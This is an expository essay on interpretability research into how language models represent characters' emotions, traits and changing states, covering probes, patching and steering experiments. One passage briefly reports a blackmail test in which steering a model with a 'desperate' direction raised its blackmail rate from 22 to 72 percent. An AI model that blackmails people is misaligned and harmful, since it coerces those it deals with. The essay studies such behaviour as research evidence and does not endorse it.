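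The direction for the human's anger, measured on the human's own words, was nearly the same as the direction for the assistant's anger, measured on the assistant's own words. The two directions for the listener's anger were also very similar. But the direction for the speaker's anger was nearly orthogonal to the direction for the listener's, so an activation could contain a lot of one and none of the other. The pattern was the same when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to have one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for whoever is listening, and none for a particular character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls such representations "relationally indexed".

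This is a problem for a strict version of the local view, because activations at the assistant's words contain information about a person who isn't speaking. But the information seems to be represented in a form suited to the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a plain greeting and steered its answer with the other-speaker directions. With "afraid" it offered reassurance, and with "angry" it apologized. The present-speaker directions most similar to the other-speaker direction for "angry" were those for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. So the other-speaker directions may represent how to respond to a person's emotion as much as the emotion itself.

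The steering results are uneven, and several answers were incoherent. The researchers also acknowledge that the similarities could come from the dialogues. If the model that wrote them tended to make one person apologetic when the other was angry, the directions would reflect that pattern.

The projection onto a feature's direction can vanish while the information remains in the model. Suppose a researcher found a direction for the user's anger in the user's own messages. The projection onto that direction would fall when the assistant began to reply, and the researcher might conclude that the model no longer represented the anger. The slot view starts from a similar observation about characters in lists.

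### The search for a state that is always present

The results so far come from directions found where an emotion was being expressed, which might favour the local view. The probe that Sofroniew and colleagues trained to detect a speaker's emotion at every token avoids this problem. It was a linear classifier, and its training data came from five kinds of dialogue, each of which opens with a preamble that describes how one character feels. The classifier had to pick that emotion out of 15 from the activations at the character's turns. On the tenth of the data that they held out, it did far better than the 6.7 percent that guessing would achieve:

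| What the speaker does after the preamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays another | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral, unrelated subject | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else who feels another emotion | 82.6% |

These figures may be weaker evidence for the persistent-record view than they appear. The classifier did better on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones, which is odd and suggests that it was using something besides the emotion. It may have used clues in the wording. In four of the five kinds, a language model wrote the preamble and the speaker's words together, and instructing the model to hide the emotion doesn't guarantee that the wording contains no trace of it.

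The neutral conversations are the exception. The researchers used existing dialogues and added only a preamble, so the speaker's words could not depend on the emotion. Accuracy dropped to 38.6 percent, still nearly six times chance, and the information must have come from the preamble through attention. This is probably the study's best evidence for a lasting record, but it doesn't show that the model kept the emotion attached to the character. The preamble states the emotion outright, so the classifier could succeed from a trace of the word "furious" even if the model no longer represented who was furious.

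Sofroniew and colleagues declined to call the result a persistent emotional state because the classifier did poorly on natural documents. Even the top-ranked passages had little emotional content, and the projections were very small. The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

This is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out such a state. A passage where someone conceals a feeling, or talks about something else, would look unemotional to a reader who saw only that passage. Ranking passages by their highest projections also favours features that spike, whereas a lasting state might be moderate everywhere and never reach the top of the list. The small size of the projections is stronger evidence against a lasting state, since a state the model maintained in ordinary text should produce reasonably large projections there. But the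 classifier might have found a poor direction for a state that does exist.

The researchers tried again with only dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. They used 100 dialogues for each of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 emotions and averaged the activations for each hidden emotion. If the model represented a character's inner state, this should have been a good way to find it.

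The directions they found instead represent the act of not expressing an emotion, so the researchers call them *emotion deflection* directions. The one for hidden anger was active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be. The researchers also steered the model as it wrote the next line for David, a man whose creditor has threatened to kill him. David admits that he is afraid when the model isn't steered, but says he isn't afraid of anything when they add the hidden-fear direction. In one version of the blackmail test, steering with the ordinary "desperate" direction raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent, but steering with the deflection directions had little or no effect on blackmail in their tests. If the character were concealing an inner anger, we would expect it to affect what the character does as well as how it talks.

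This is good evidence for the local view. The researchers looked for an emotion that the character kept throughout the conversation, but found a representation of what the character was doing with the current words.

### Where a lasting state could still be

Sofroniew and colleagues left open two possibilities, a nonlinear record and one implicit in the keys and values. These have different consequences for the storm sentences.

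A *nonlinear* record is one that no single direction can reveal. Suppose a model represented Mara's patience as a positive number along some direction in sentences about weather and as an equal negative number in sentences about boats. The projection would average to zero across both kinds of sentence, and a linear probe trained on them together would not detect the record. A more flexible probe that also used the kind of sentence could read it. If something like this happens, the persistent-record view could be right even though no experiment with simple projections would detect the record.

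The model computes the key and value at "thunder" from the residual stream at "thunder", so they can't contain anything about Mara that the residual stream there lacks. A record of Mara that exists only implicitly in the keys and values must therefore be at earlier positions, such as the words that refer to her, and attention would retrieve it when it became relevant, as the local view holds.

A character could seem to stay in one mood even if the model keeps no lasting state, because at each new token the model can attend to the same earlier passages and represent a similar emotion again. However, the researchers say their methods may have missed persistently active representations.

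### From emotions to subjects

Extending these results from emotions to entities is an inference. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many of their findings about emotion directions to apply to other concepts, and part of the explanation for why emotion representations are local applies to entities too. Attention can recover Mara's job or name as easily as her mood, and the residual stream has limited room for all of them.

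But emotions change unusually often. A character can be hopeful at the start of a scene and furious by the end, so a model that kept representing the last emotion it had read about would often be wrong, and would do better to work out the relevant one each time. The subject of a story may stay the same for pages, so a model could keep representing it and seldom be wrong. The evidence for slow features also concerned fields of study and themes, which change much less often than moods. A model could keep a record of the subject but represent emotions only where they matter.

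Mara's patience is an intermediate case. "Patient" is one of the 171 emotions, and based on this study, the projection onto its direction should be high near "a patient woman" and low once the wind rises. But Mara's patience is a lasting trait, and the direction comes from stories about how someone feels in a particular scene. A low projection at "thunder" would therefore show that the model wasn't representing anyone as feeling patient during the storm. It could still be representing Mara, or even the fact that she is a patient person, along directions that the study did not measure.

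## The case that a few entities are held at once in separate slots

On the slot view, the model represents Mara's patience along a different direction once the text turns to something else. Bogdan and Lindsey, at Anthropic, built a probe to find several directions for the same trait, and used it to detect the traits of two characters at a single position. They then tested whether the model uses both, and found that it does so only for some questions.

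### Lists of unrelated characters

They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Four sentences about each character imply one of 15 traits, such as patience, bravery or ambition. George, for example, collects smooth stones from riverbeds and rolls them between his fingers in meetings, which is presumably meant to imply that he is calm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the descriptions.

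The researchers ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and recorded the residual stream at layer 45 of 64, only at the full stops of the four sentences. This gave 32 vectors per prompt. Full stops are easy to compare across prompts, and early checks suggested that they encode current and past traits more robustly than random tokens do.

The description of the next character, Mark, gives no further sign that George is calm, so these lists avoid the main problem with the evidence for slow features. If one character's trait doesn't help predict the next one's, and a probe can still decode George's trait at the full stops in Mark's description, attention must have carried it there.

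### A probe with several sets of weights

In the shorter list "Alice is tall. Bob is cool," an ordinary linear probe trained to predict the trait of whichever character the text is describing will output "cool" on Bob's sentence. If the model also represents Alice's height there, but along another direction, the probe will not detect it.

The researcher could train a new probe on Bob's sentence with Alice's trait as the label, but this would take a separate probe for every combination of character and position, each with little training data. Pooling all the combinations into one ordinary probe fails because it gives a single answer at each position, so it can't read both "tall" and "cool" from the same vector.

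The multi-slot probe has *K* sets of weights, which all the characters share, and a small *router* for each place in the list. Given the activation $h_t$ at position *t*, it predicts the trait of character *e* in three steps:

1. The router for character *e* decides how much to rely on each set of weights. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and turns the results into *K* shares that sum to one: $\alpha_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t)$.
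2. Each set of weights gives every trait a score: $z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t$.
3. The probe averages the *K* lists of scores according to the shares and converts the result into probabilities:

$$p_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

At the full stop after "cool", Alice's router can put nearly all its share on one set of weights and Bob's router on another, so the probe can read both traits from the same vector. With only one set, every share equals 1, so the probe gives the same answer for both characters.

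Bogdan and Lindsey trained the weights and routers together to predict, at each full stop, the trait of every character introduced so far, which makes 144 predictions per prompt. They did not assign a purpose to any set of weights. They tested the probe on the held-out fifth of the prompts, and used four sets of weights for the main analysis because more sets added little.

### Current and previous characters

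The probe predicted a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's own description, and it also did well from the next character's description. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list. The routers consistently used one set of weights for the character being described and another for the character before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*.

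The probe's overall accuracy depended on how many slots it had:

| Model and text | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, lists | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, lists | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, lists | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, conversations | 29.2% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 56.4% |

The current character accounts for 32 of the 144 predictions. A probe that always got those right and guessed the rest would score about 27 percent, close to the figures for one slot. If it also always got the previous character right, it would score about 46 percent, close to the figures for two slots.

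If the four-slot probe made no mistakes on the current and previous characters in Qwen3-32B, its 56.3 percent accuracy would imply about 25 percent accuracy on the older ones, compared with about 7 percent from guessing. The probe could reach that 25 percent by getting the first character right about 70 percent of the time and guessing the rest. The result is therefore evidence that the model keeps a record of two or three characters, but not that it keeps a record of everyone mentioned.

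Bogdan and Lindsey conclude from the two Qwen models that larger models represent characters other than the current one more strongly. But with four slots, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored barely higher than the Qwen model with 0.6 billion, so the model family may matter as much as the size.

The two slots use different directions. The correlation between their weights was only .11, so a probe for "the current character is calm" would be of little use for detecting whether the previous one is. The slots also don't appear to be rotated versions of each other. A rotation would preserve the similarities among traits, so if "calm" and "patient" were close together in one slot, they would be equally close in the other. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was .34, which is too low for a pure rotation, though noise in the learned weights would also reduce it.

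A more flexible probe can more easily find a pattern that isn't in the model. To check for this, Bogdan and Lindsey trained an independent linear classifier for each combination of character and position. These classifiers had no routers and shared no weights, but their accuracy showed the same pattern, with 50.3 percent overall, so the slots are unlikely to be an artifact of the routing. Bogdan and Lindsey also infer that the model represents older characters weakly, rather than in a form the multi-slot probe missed, because the independent classifiers should have found such a form. This inference is less secure. Each classifier had much less training data than the shared probe and could have missed a faint linear signal, and none could detect a nonlinear one.

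### Slots in conversation

The researchers also trained a five-slot probe on conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again. A third slot's functions included representing the first character throughout the later turns. A fourth slot represented characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described earlier.

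No slot belonged permanently to the user or the assistant, which matches the present-speaker and other-speaker directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions.

Characters the user described remained decodable somewhat longer than characters the assistant described. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest this may be because training for conversation teaches a model that its reply depends more on the user's last message than the user's message depends on its own. In another version, each speaker described themselves in one turn, with statements such as "I wake at dawn". The model represented these self-descriptions much as it represented descriptions of other people, so there was no sign of a special place for information about itself.

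The additional slots are less dependable than the main two. Qwen3-0.6B had only the current-entity and prior-entity slots, and the Qwen and Llama models organized conversations differently. The clean structure also broke down when a turn described several entities, as is common in fiction.

### Questions about neighbours in a list

To test whether the model uses the slots, the researchers used patching and steering. The lists in these experiments were shorter, with one sentence for each of six characters (Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine). The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer so that the next token would show its choice.

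The model could answer one question, "Who came after Alice?", with something like an *induction head*, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "John Smith" and later "John" again, such a head makes "Smith" more likely as the next word. Bogdan and Lindsey expected a similar mechanism for whole entities. If the words about Bob encode that the previous character was Alice, a head can match "previous character: Alice" to those words and retrieve Bob's name.

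To test this, they prepared a second list in which Alice and Carol had changed places:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | Zed | Alice | Bob | Carol | David | Elaine |
| Source of the patch | Zed | Carol | Bob | Alice | David | Elaine |

They then copied the activations at Bob's and David's words from the second list into a run on the original. Bob and David have the same positions and sentences in both lists, but different people come just before them. In the patched run, Alice's words still came just before Bob's, but David's activations came from a list in which he followed Alice.

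Over 200 trials, the patch moved the model's answer away from Bob and towards David. Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which a head finds Bob's words by their keys. These results are good evidence that the model uses prior-entity information to answer this question.

### Why the conflict test used steering

The researchers also asked whether any two adjacent characters had opposite traits, such as "cheerful" and "gloomy". Patching would have given a misleading answer here. Suppose Alice is tall and Bob is cool, and the patch replaces Bob's activations with those from a list in which Alice is uncool. The model may already have detected the conflict in that list by the end of Bob's sentence. The patch would then transfer that conclusion along with the information about Alice, so a "yes" would not show which of the two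 had caused it.

Steering changes only the information about Alice and leaves the model to find the conflict. From 1,000 lists with random traits, Bogdan and Lindsey computed $v^{\text{prior}}(x)$, the mean activation at a character's trait word when the character before has trait *x*. At the word "cool" they then added

$$\Delta = 0.1\,\big(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\big)$$

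This makes Bob's activations represent the previous character as uncool instead of tall. The researchers used a small factor of 0.1 because they steered at every layer, and stronger steering seemed to destroy the representation of Bob's own trait.

Adding this vector to the input of the feed-forward networks made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. Adding it to the keys and values did not make the model detect a conflict. So the feed-forward networks at Bob's word seem to combine his trait with Alice's, which would explain why the model carries her trait there.

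When the researchers steered Alice's trait at her own word, the model became more likely to answer "yes" whichever direction they steered, as if the steering had disrupted it. But the effect at Bob's word changed sign with the vector, so general disruption is a poor explanation for it.

### Questions about one character

The same lists gave a very different result when the question concerned a single character. In one test, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was tall in the source list and funny in the original, where nobody was tall. Copying the activations at Alice's words made the model more likely to answer "yes", but copying those at Bob's words, which should encode that the previous character is tall, had virtually no effect.

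Another test asked for the name of the tall character. The source list swapped the traits of Alice and Carol, so the correct answer there was Carol. Patching Alice's and Carol's own words changed the answer, but patching the words of the characters who followed them did not. Bogdan and Lindsey also mention, only briefly, an experiment in which steering with prior-entity directions had no effect when the model had to recite the whole list.

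If the same holds for the lighthouse passage, patching in the storm-sentence activations from a story about a reckless Mara would leave the answer at "patient". The storm activations might contain a copy of her trait, but the model would retrieve the trait from the words about her.

In these tests, however, Alice's own words were always available. The model relied on them rather than on the copy, but it might still be able to use the copy if it had nothing else.

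### Taking away the original

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base, a smaller relative of Bogdan and Lindsey's model, with 100 famous names and five prompts. One prompt, for example, introduces Einstein as a friend and then asks for the friend's name. The researchers set the attention from the answer position to the name to zero. The words in between could still attend to the name, and the answer position could still attend to those words. The model could therefore have retrieved the name from them if they held a usable copy, but almost all its answers were wrong.

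One prompt was a short list with a person's name among an apple, a mouse and a flute. "Flute" came directly after the name, so if the model keeps a prior-entity slot for such a list, the activation at "flute" should have held the name in that slot. The model evidently could not retrieve it from there.

The reverse cut, which let the answer position attend to the name but stopped the words in between from doing so, gave a more surprising result. Almost half the time, the model gave another form of the person's name, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five prompts, it often gave a wrong name or no name. On those two prompts, the answer position attended much less to the name after the cut. When the researchers restored that attention to its usual strength, nearly all the answers again referred to the right person.

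So the words after a name can matter even if they don't contain the name. He and colleagues think these words guide later attention to the right place. In the lighthouse passage, the storm sentences might similarly carry something that helps the model find Mara's words when it reaches "she", without carrying her name or patience. A probe for her traits would not detect this information, but the model would still do worse without it.

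The researchers report one exception. When they added a correct description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", the model recovered more names without access to the original, although most answers were still wrong. An incorrect description or the phrase "a human" did not help. They conclude that closely associated words can store the name. But a model that had lost the name might also guess "Einstein" from the description alone, which would produce the same results in all these conditions. Blocking the description's access to the name would show which explanation is right.

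This study is the nearest independent test of whether a later position holds a copy good enough for the model to answer from, and its result agrees with Bogdan and Lindsey's. It does not replicate the slot study, because it concerns famous names rather than traits and most of its prompts introduce only one entity.

### Other evidence that use depends on the question

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied scenes in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting. When a scene had a single object, probes on Qwen2.5-3B could read both colours from the object's later mention, with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.94 (chance is 0.25). One position can therefore hold two conflicting values for the same object.

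With two objects, such as a cup and a bowl, the result was much weaker. At a later mention of the cup, the cup's own colours were only 7 percentage points easier to decode than the bowl's, and this advantage vanished within about 16 sentences of filler. The position contained the colours but little information about which object they belonged to. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads the pairing from its source when needed. Their models had about 3 billion parameters and they probed the object's name rather than a full stop, so a larger model probed at a more suitable position might show more separation.

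They also found that a model can use different parts of an activation for different questions about the same fact. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule under which blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. They then searched for a small set of directions along which swapping the activation's content between two runs would change the colour the model reported. This set changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. A set trained to change the recipient did so every time, and also changed the reported colour in 32 percent of cases.

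In Falcon3-3B, the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49 percent of cases, so the separation is only partial. It still makes Bogdan and Lindsey's result seem less odd. A model may use a piece of information for some kinds of question and not others, so each kind needs its own test.

### Two subjects and one object

If positions keep two entities in separate slots but the model can't answer ordinary questions from the prior-entity slot, the model should have trouble with a sentence that puts two facts into the same position. Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Linguists call this standard English construction *right-node raising*, and *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* illustrates it with "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA".

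When the model processes "Alice prepares", the object has not yet appeared, and the model can't go back to add it later. The earliest position where it can represent "Alice prepares food" is therefore the word "food". The same is true of "Bob consumes food", so both bindings first become available at the same token. With the second sentence included, each person and each verb occurs with both objects, so the model has to link Alice's *preparing* to food, rather than link Alice and preparing to food separately.

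The researchers wrote 100 such pairs and asked four questions about each by having the model complete phrases like "Alice is the one who prepares". There were two control conditions:

- **Separate sentences.** Each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."
- **Object first.** The sentence began with the object, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model can then store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

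Guessing between the two objects gives 50 percent accuracy. A model that stored only one binding per token, one at "food" and one at "drinks", could reach 75 percent by answering the two questions about those bindings correctly and guessing the other two.

Qwen3-32B barely exceeded chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect with separate sentences, and they did substantially better when the object came first. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the original sentences.

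The controls make it unlikely that the models failed because they were generally confused about who did what, but they don't rule out a misreading of the grammar. "Alice prepares" can be a complete clause, and a model that read it that way would have nothing for her to prepare. Neither control can be misread this way. Verbs that always need an object, as in "Alice makes and Bob wants food", would be a better test of whether the shared token caused the failure.

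Bogdan and Lindsey did not examine the activations of the models that succeeded, so how those models succeed is unknown. The models might combine each subject and verb into a single direction, such as "Alice prepares", and place both directions on "food". They might instead use two slots on "food", one for "Alice" and "prepares" and one for "Bob" and "consumes". They might also put one fact on "food" and the other on the full stop, so that neither token has to hold both. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a related mechanism in other models, binding IDs, which are internal markers that an entity shares with its attributes.

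A model could also succeed by reasoning before it answers. It would only have to restate the pair as four simple sentences, which nearly every model understands. The researchers tried to prevent this by writing the start of the answer themselves, but outsiders can't verify what a closed model does before its first visible token. Users of Google's developer forum, including Amit_Tzah in *Please give us the option to disable thinking for Gemini 3*, have complained that they can't switch off Gemini 3's reasoning. This is weak evidence and concerns only one of the two models that succeeded, but it is a reason not to treat their success as proof that they store bindings better.

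### From lists to stories

Bogdan and Lindsey's probe found the slots in lists with four sentences per character, but they tested whether the model uses the slots by changing activations in lists with one short sentence per character. Their patches also replaced whole activations at every layer, not just the content along the probe's directions at layer 45. The model plausibly uses the same slots in both kinds of list, but no experiment has removed the probe's prior-entity directions and shown that the model loses an ability.

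The lists are also unusually regular. Every description has the same length and ends with the same sentence, which clearly marks where the next character begins. Mechanisms that work on short, regular lists may not extend to longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that matching entities by their position in a list generalizes poorly as the list grows, and that models combine it with other methods.

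The researchers chose full stops partly because earlier traits were easier to read there, which probably favoured the slot view. In the lighthouse passage, Mara's patience might be decodable at the end of the sentence about the wind but not at the word "wind". A record that appears only at the ends of sentences would be more like a series of summaries than a continuous representation.

A storm could displace Mara only if the slots track more than characters. In the lists, each new character begins a new paragraph, so the prior-entity slot might hold whatever the previous paragraph was about, even if that wasn't a person. If only another character can displace Mara, an ordinary probe trained on her own sentence should still detect her at "thunder". Lists that alternate people with landscapes would show whether the slots track only characters.

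## Whether the model updates its record as it reads or assembles it when asked

Mara is as patient at the end of the lighthouse passage as at the start, so a model can answer questions about her from the opening sentence alone. The boats are a harder case because they start out moored and then slip their moorings. If the model keeps a running record, its activations at "thunder" should represent the boats as adrift. If it looks up facts only when they are needed, those activations needn't represent the boats at all, because the model can still attend to the sentence about the moorings. Texts in which facts change therefore separate the persistent-record view from the local view more clearly than texts in which they don't.

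### Early evidence for an updated record

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a record in two older language models, BART and T5. Some of their texts described beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers trained linear probes to recover each beaker's final contents. With T5, the probe got a beaker's contents exactly right 75.5 percent of the time. But assuming that every beaker still had its initial contents was right 62.7 percent of the time, because an instruction changes at most two beakers. The probe got all the beakers in a text right only 14.3 percent of the time, though the no-change assumption never did.

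A patching experiment gave stronger evidence. One text described emptying the first beaker, and another described emptying the second. The researchers copied the activations at the description of the second beaker from the second text's run into the first's. This created a situation in which both beakers were empty, which neither text described. T5's next instruction fitted this situation 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original texts.

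However, BART and T5 read the text with an encoder, in which every position can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The probe found a beaker's final contents mainly at the words that first described it, which is possible only because the encoder can use the later instructions to revise those activations. Most current language models read only forwards, so later instructions cannot change the activations at the first description, and an updated record would have to be at a later position.

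### Seven boxes

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a test that gives a model an initial situation and a series of operations in plain English, then asks for the final situation. Of the models tested without further training, only the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI had pretrained on large amounts of code, could do this. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) used a version of the test with seven boxes and 1 to 12 operations. It separately scored questions about boxes that no operation had affected, since a model can answer those by copying from the initial description.

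These results concern only the models' answers. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the box task to study what happens inside the model. A problem looks like this:

> The lamp is in Box 0, the rope is in Box 1, the cup and the coin are in Box 2, … Put the map into Box 1. Remove the coin from Box 2. Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

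The correct answer is the rope, the map and the lamp. *Put* always introduces a new object, *remove* takes one out, and *move* transfers one between boxes. The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B (a version of Meta's Llama with extra training on code) and Llama-3.1-70B, but ran most of their experiments on CodeLlama-13B. They compared four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What linear probes should find at the final token |
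|---|---|
| The model updates every box as it reads | The contents of all the boxes |
| It gathers what it needs once the question names a box | The contents of that box only |
| It then applies the operations one after another, layer by layer | The box's earlier contents, in earlier layers |
| It applies them all together | The final contents, with earlier contents no easier to decode in earlier layers |

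To test the first two, they trained three sets of probes on the residual stream at the final "the", just before the answer. Each set had one probe for each of the 100 possible objects:

- *Global* probes say which of the seven boxes the object is in, or that it is in none.
- *Local* probes say whether the object is in the box that the question asks about.
- *Mention* probes say whether the text has mentioned the object.

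Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given problem, so a probe could score well by always predicting "absent". The researchers therefore also computed accuracy on only the objects mentioned in the text. On this measure, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

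The local score is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always answered "no" would be right 86 percent of the time if each of the seven boxes held one object. Two other figures are more informative. The local probes found 63 percent of the objects in the queried box, and 57 percent of the objects they placed there were really there. The global score is also weaker than a comparison with guessing suggests. If the objects were spread evenly, a probe that was right about the queried box and guessed the contents of the others would score about 0.25. The global score therefore suggests that the probe found little information about the other six boxes, as the local view predicts.

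A running record might be easier to find before the question, so the researchers tried other positions. Probes at the full stop after the last operation did no better than those at "the", although Bogdan and Lindsey found characters' traits easiest to decode at full stops. The researchers also probed the box number in each operation, where the model has just read which object goes where. Those probes found only 29 percent of the box's current contents, and only 13 percent of their positive answers were correct. But they read only the last layer, where activations mostly serve to predict the next token, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers.

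Failing to find a running record in CodeLlama-13B is also weak evidence about models that can do the task, because CodeLlama-13B mostly fails at it. Without worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 28.5 percent of cases with two operations on that box, and in 2.4 percent with seven. Llama-3.1-70B reaches 91 percent accuracy after one operation when the prompt includes two worked examples, but the researchers probed it without examples, where it managed 29 percent. Probing it with the examples would be a fairer test.

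### Which objects were mentioned

The mention probes did well, but probes could not reliably decode from the same activation where the coin was, or whether it was still in a box. The activation at the end of the text therefore seems to contain something like a list of the objects that have appeared, without their boxes. A researcher who had trained only mention probes would have been able to decode "coin" several sentences after the text mentioned it, and might have concluded that the model was keeping track of the coin.

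A transformer can carry a list of objects more easily than a record of which box each object is in. A head that spreads its attention over the whole text copies a blend of all the object words, and a probe can pick out each word from the blend. But a blend of "rope", "cup", "Box 1" and "Box 2" is the same whichever box each object is in. To preserve the pairings, the head would have to copy each object in a form that also specified its box.

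Even the list may not be a lasting record. The next word after "Box 1 contains the" should name an object, and the objects in the text are the obvious candidates. When Tang and colleagues added a sentence about removing an object, the model's scores for most objects in the text went up, which they interpret as a general boost for anything mentioned. The mention probes may therefore have been detecting candidates for the next word, as the local view would predict. Training the probes where no object name is expected, such as in the middle of a sentence about the weather, could test this.

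### Why earlier contents don't appear in earlier layers

A model that assembles its record only when asked could still work through the operations in order. At the final token, one layer might represent the original contents of Box 1, a later layer the contents after the map went in, and a still later layer the contents after the lamp went in. Tang and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each stage and looked only at problems the model answered correctly.

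Probes for every stage improved over about the same layers, so the earlier contents were not easier to decode in earlier layers. Probes for earlier stages were less accurate. Both results are expected if the model represents only the final contents. A probe for an earlier stage can still be fairly accurate by decoding the later contents, because a box's contents are nearly the same before and after one operation.

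The model probably skips the intermediate stages because the box task seldom requires them. The final contents of Box 1 are almost always whatever was put there minus whatever was taken out, and attention can collect both from separate sentences at the same time. Attention heads retrieve the object bound to a box, and Tang and colleagues found that this retrieval is similar for objects in the initial description and objects added later.

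CodeLlama's mistakes also suggest separate lookups. On problems with a single *put*, it often named either the box's original objects or the added one, but rarely both. That would be a strange error if the model had already merged them into one record of the box.

### A tag that suppresses removed objects

Removal is harder for a system that works by lookup. A head that finds the coin in the description of Box 2 makes "coin" a more likely answer, so something else has to make it less likely once the coin is removed. To see how the model does this, Tang and colleagues compared its scores for each object with and without a removal sentence. The removed object fell in rank. It also fell, but by less, when the sentence removed it from a box the question wasn't about.

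They then trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as never present, present or removed. In CodeLlama-13B, probes applied at either the object's name or the box number could identify the status of the pair that a sentence described, at around layers 5 to 10 of 40. To test whether the model uses this information, they erased the part of the activation that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. Erasing it at "coin" in a sentence like "Remove the coin from Box 2" made the model name the coin again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect, even though the probes had been more accurate there.

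So the model seems to attach a "removed" tag to the object, regardless of the box. Word order may be part of the reason. The model processes "coin" before it reads "from Box 2", so the activation at "coin" can't encode which box the sentence will name. Sentences such as "From Box 2, remove the coin" would show whether the tag becomes specific to a box when the box is named first.

The tags also stay where the model creates them. Probes at later sentences performed almost at chance at recovering everything that had happened so far. The model apparently keeps no running list of removed objects and has to collect the separate tags at the end.

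In the original task, each object is in only one box, so a model that suppresses the coin everywhere still gives the correct answer. Tang and colleagues realized that this strategy should fail on other problems, and wrote 300 problems of each of three kinds to check. They also tried to repair the errors by erasing the tag:

| Problem | Error rate, CodeLlama-13B | Error rate, Llama-3.1-70B | Errors repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Errors repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
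|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes it from the other one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

An error here means the model left out an object that was in the box. The repair rates are for the single layer where erasing the tag worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic.

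It is impressive that an account of the model's internals predicted errors that the existing tests had missed. The pill problems are the best evidence, because their instructions are clear. The hat problems are more ambiguous. A person told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might assume the speaker had named the wrong box, and take the hat out of the box it was in.

Erasing the tag worked less well for the peach, since the model also has to register that the *put* came after the *remove*. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake, so the larger model must be sensitive to the order of operations in some way that the tag doesn't explain. (Its repair rate of 50 percent is based on only a handful of errors.)

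### Models that do compute a running state

A transformer can compute an updated state at every position if its training requires one. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models on a task like a shell game, in which the model reads a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and has to output the current order after each one. Most of the experiments used sequences of 100 rearrangements and started from Pythia-160M, which had already learned to predict ordinary text.

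Applying the rearrangements one at a time, with one layer for each, would take about 100 layers, and Pythia-160M has 12. But the result doesn't depend on how the rearrangements are grouped, provided that they stay in order:

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

One layer can therefore combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, and the next can combine pairs into groups of four. After layer $\ell$, position *t* contains the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.

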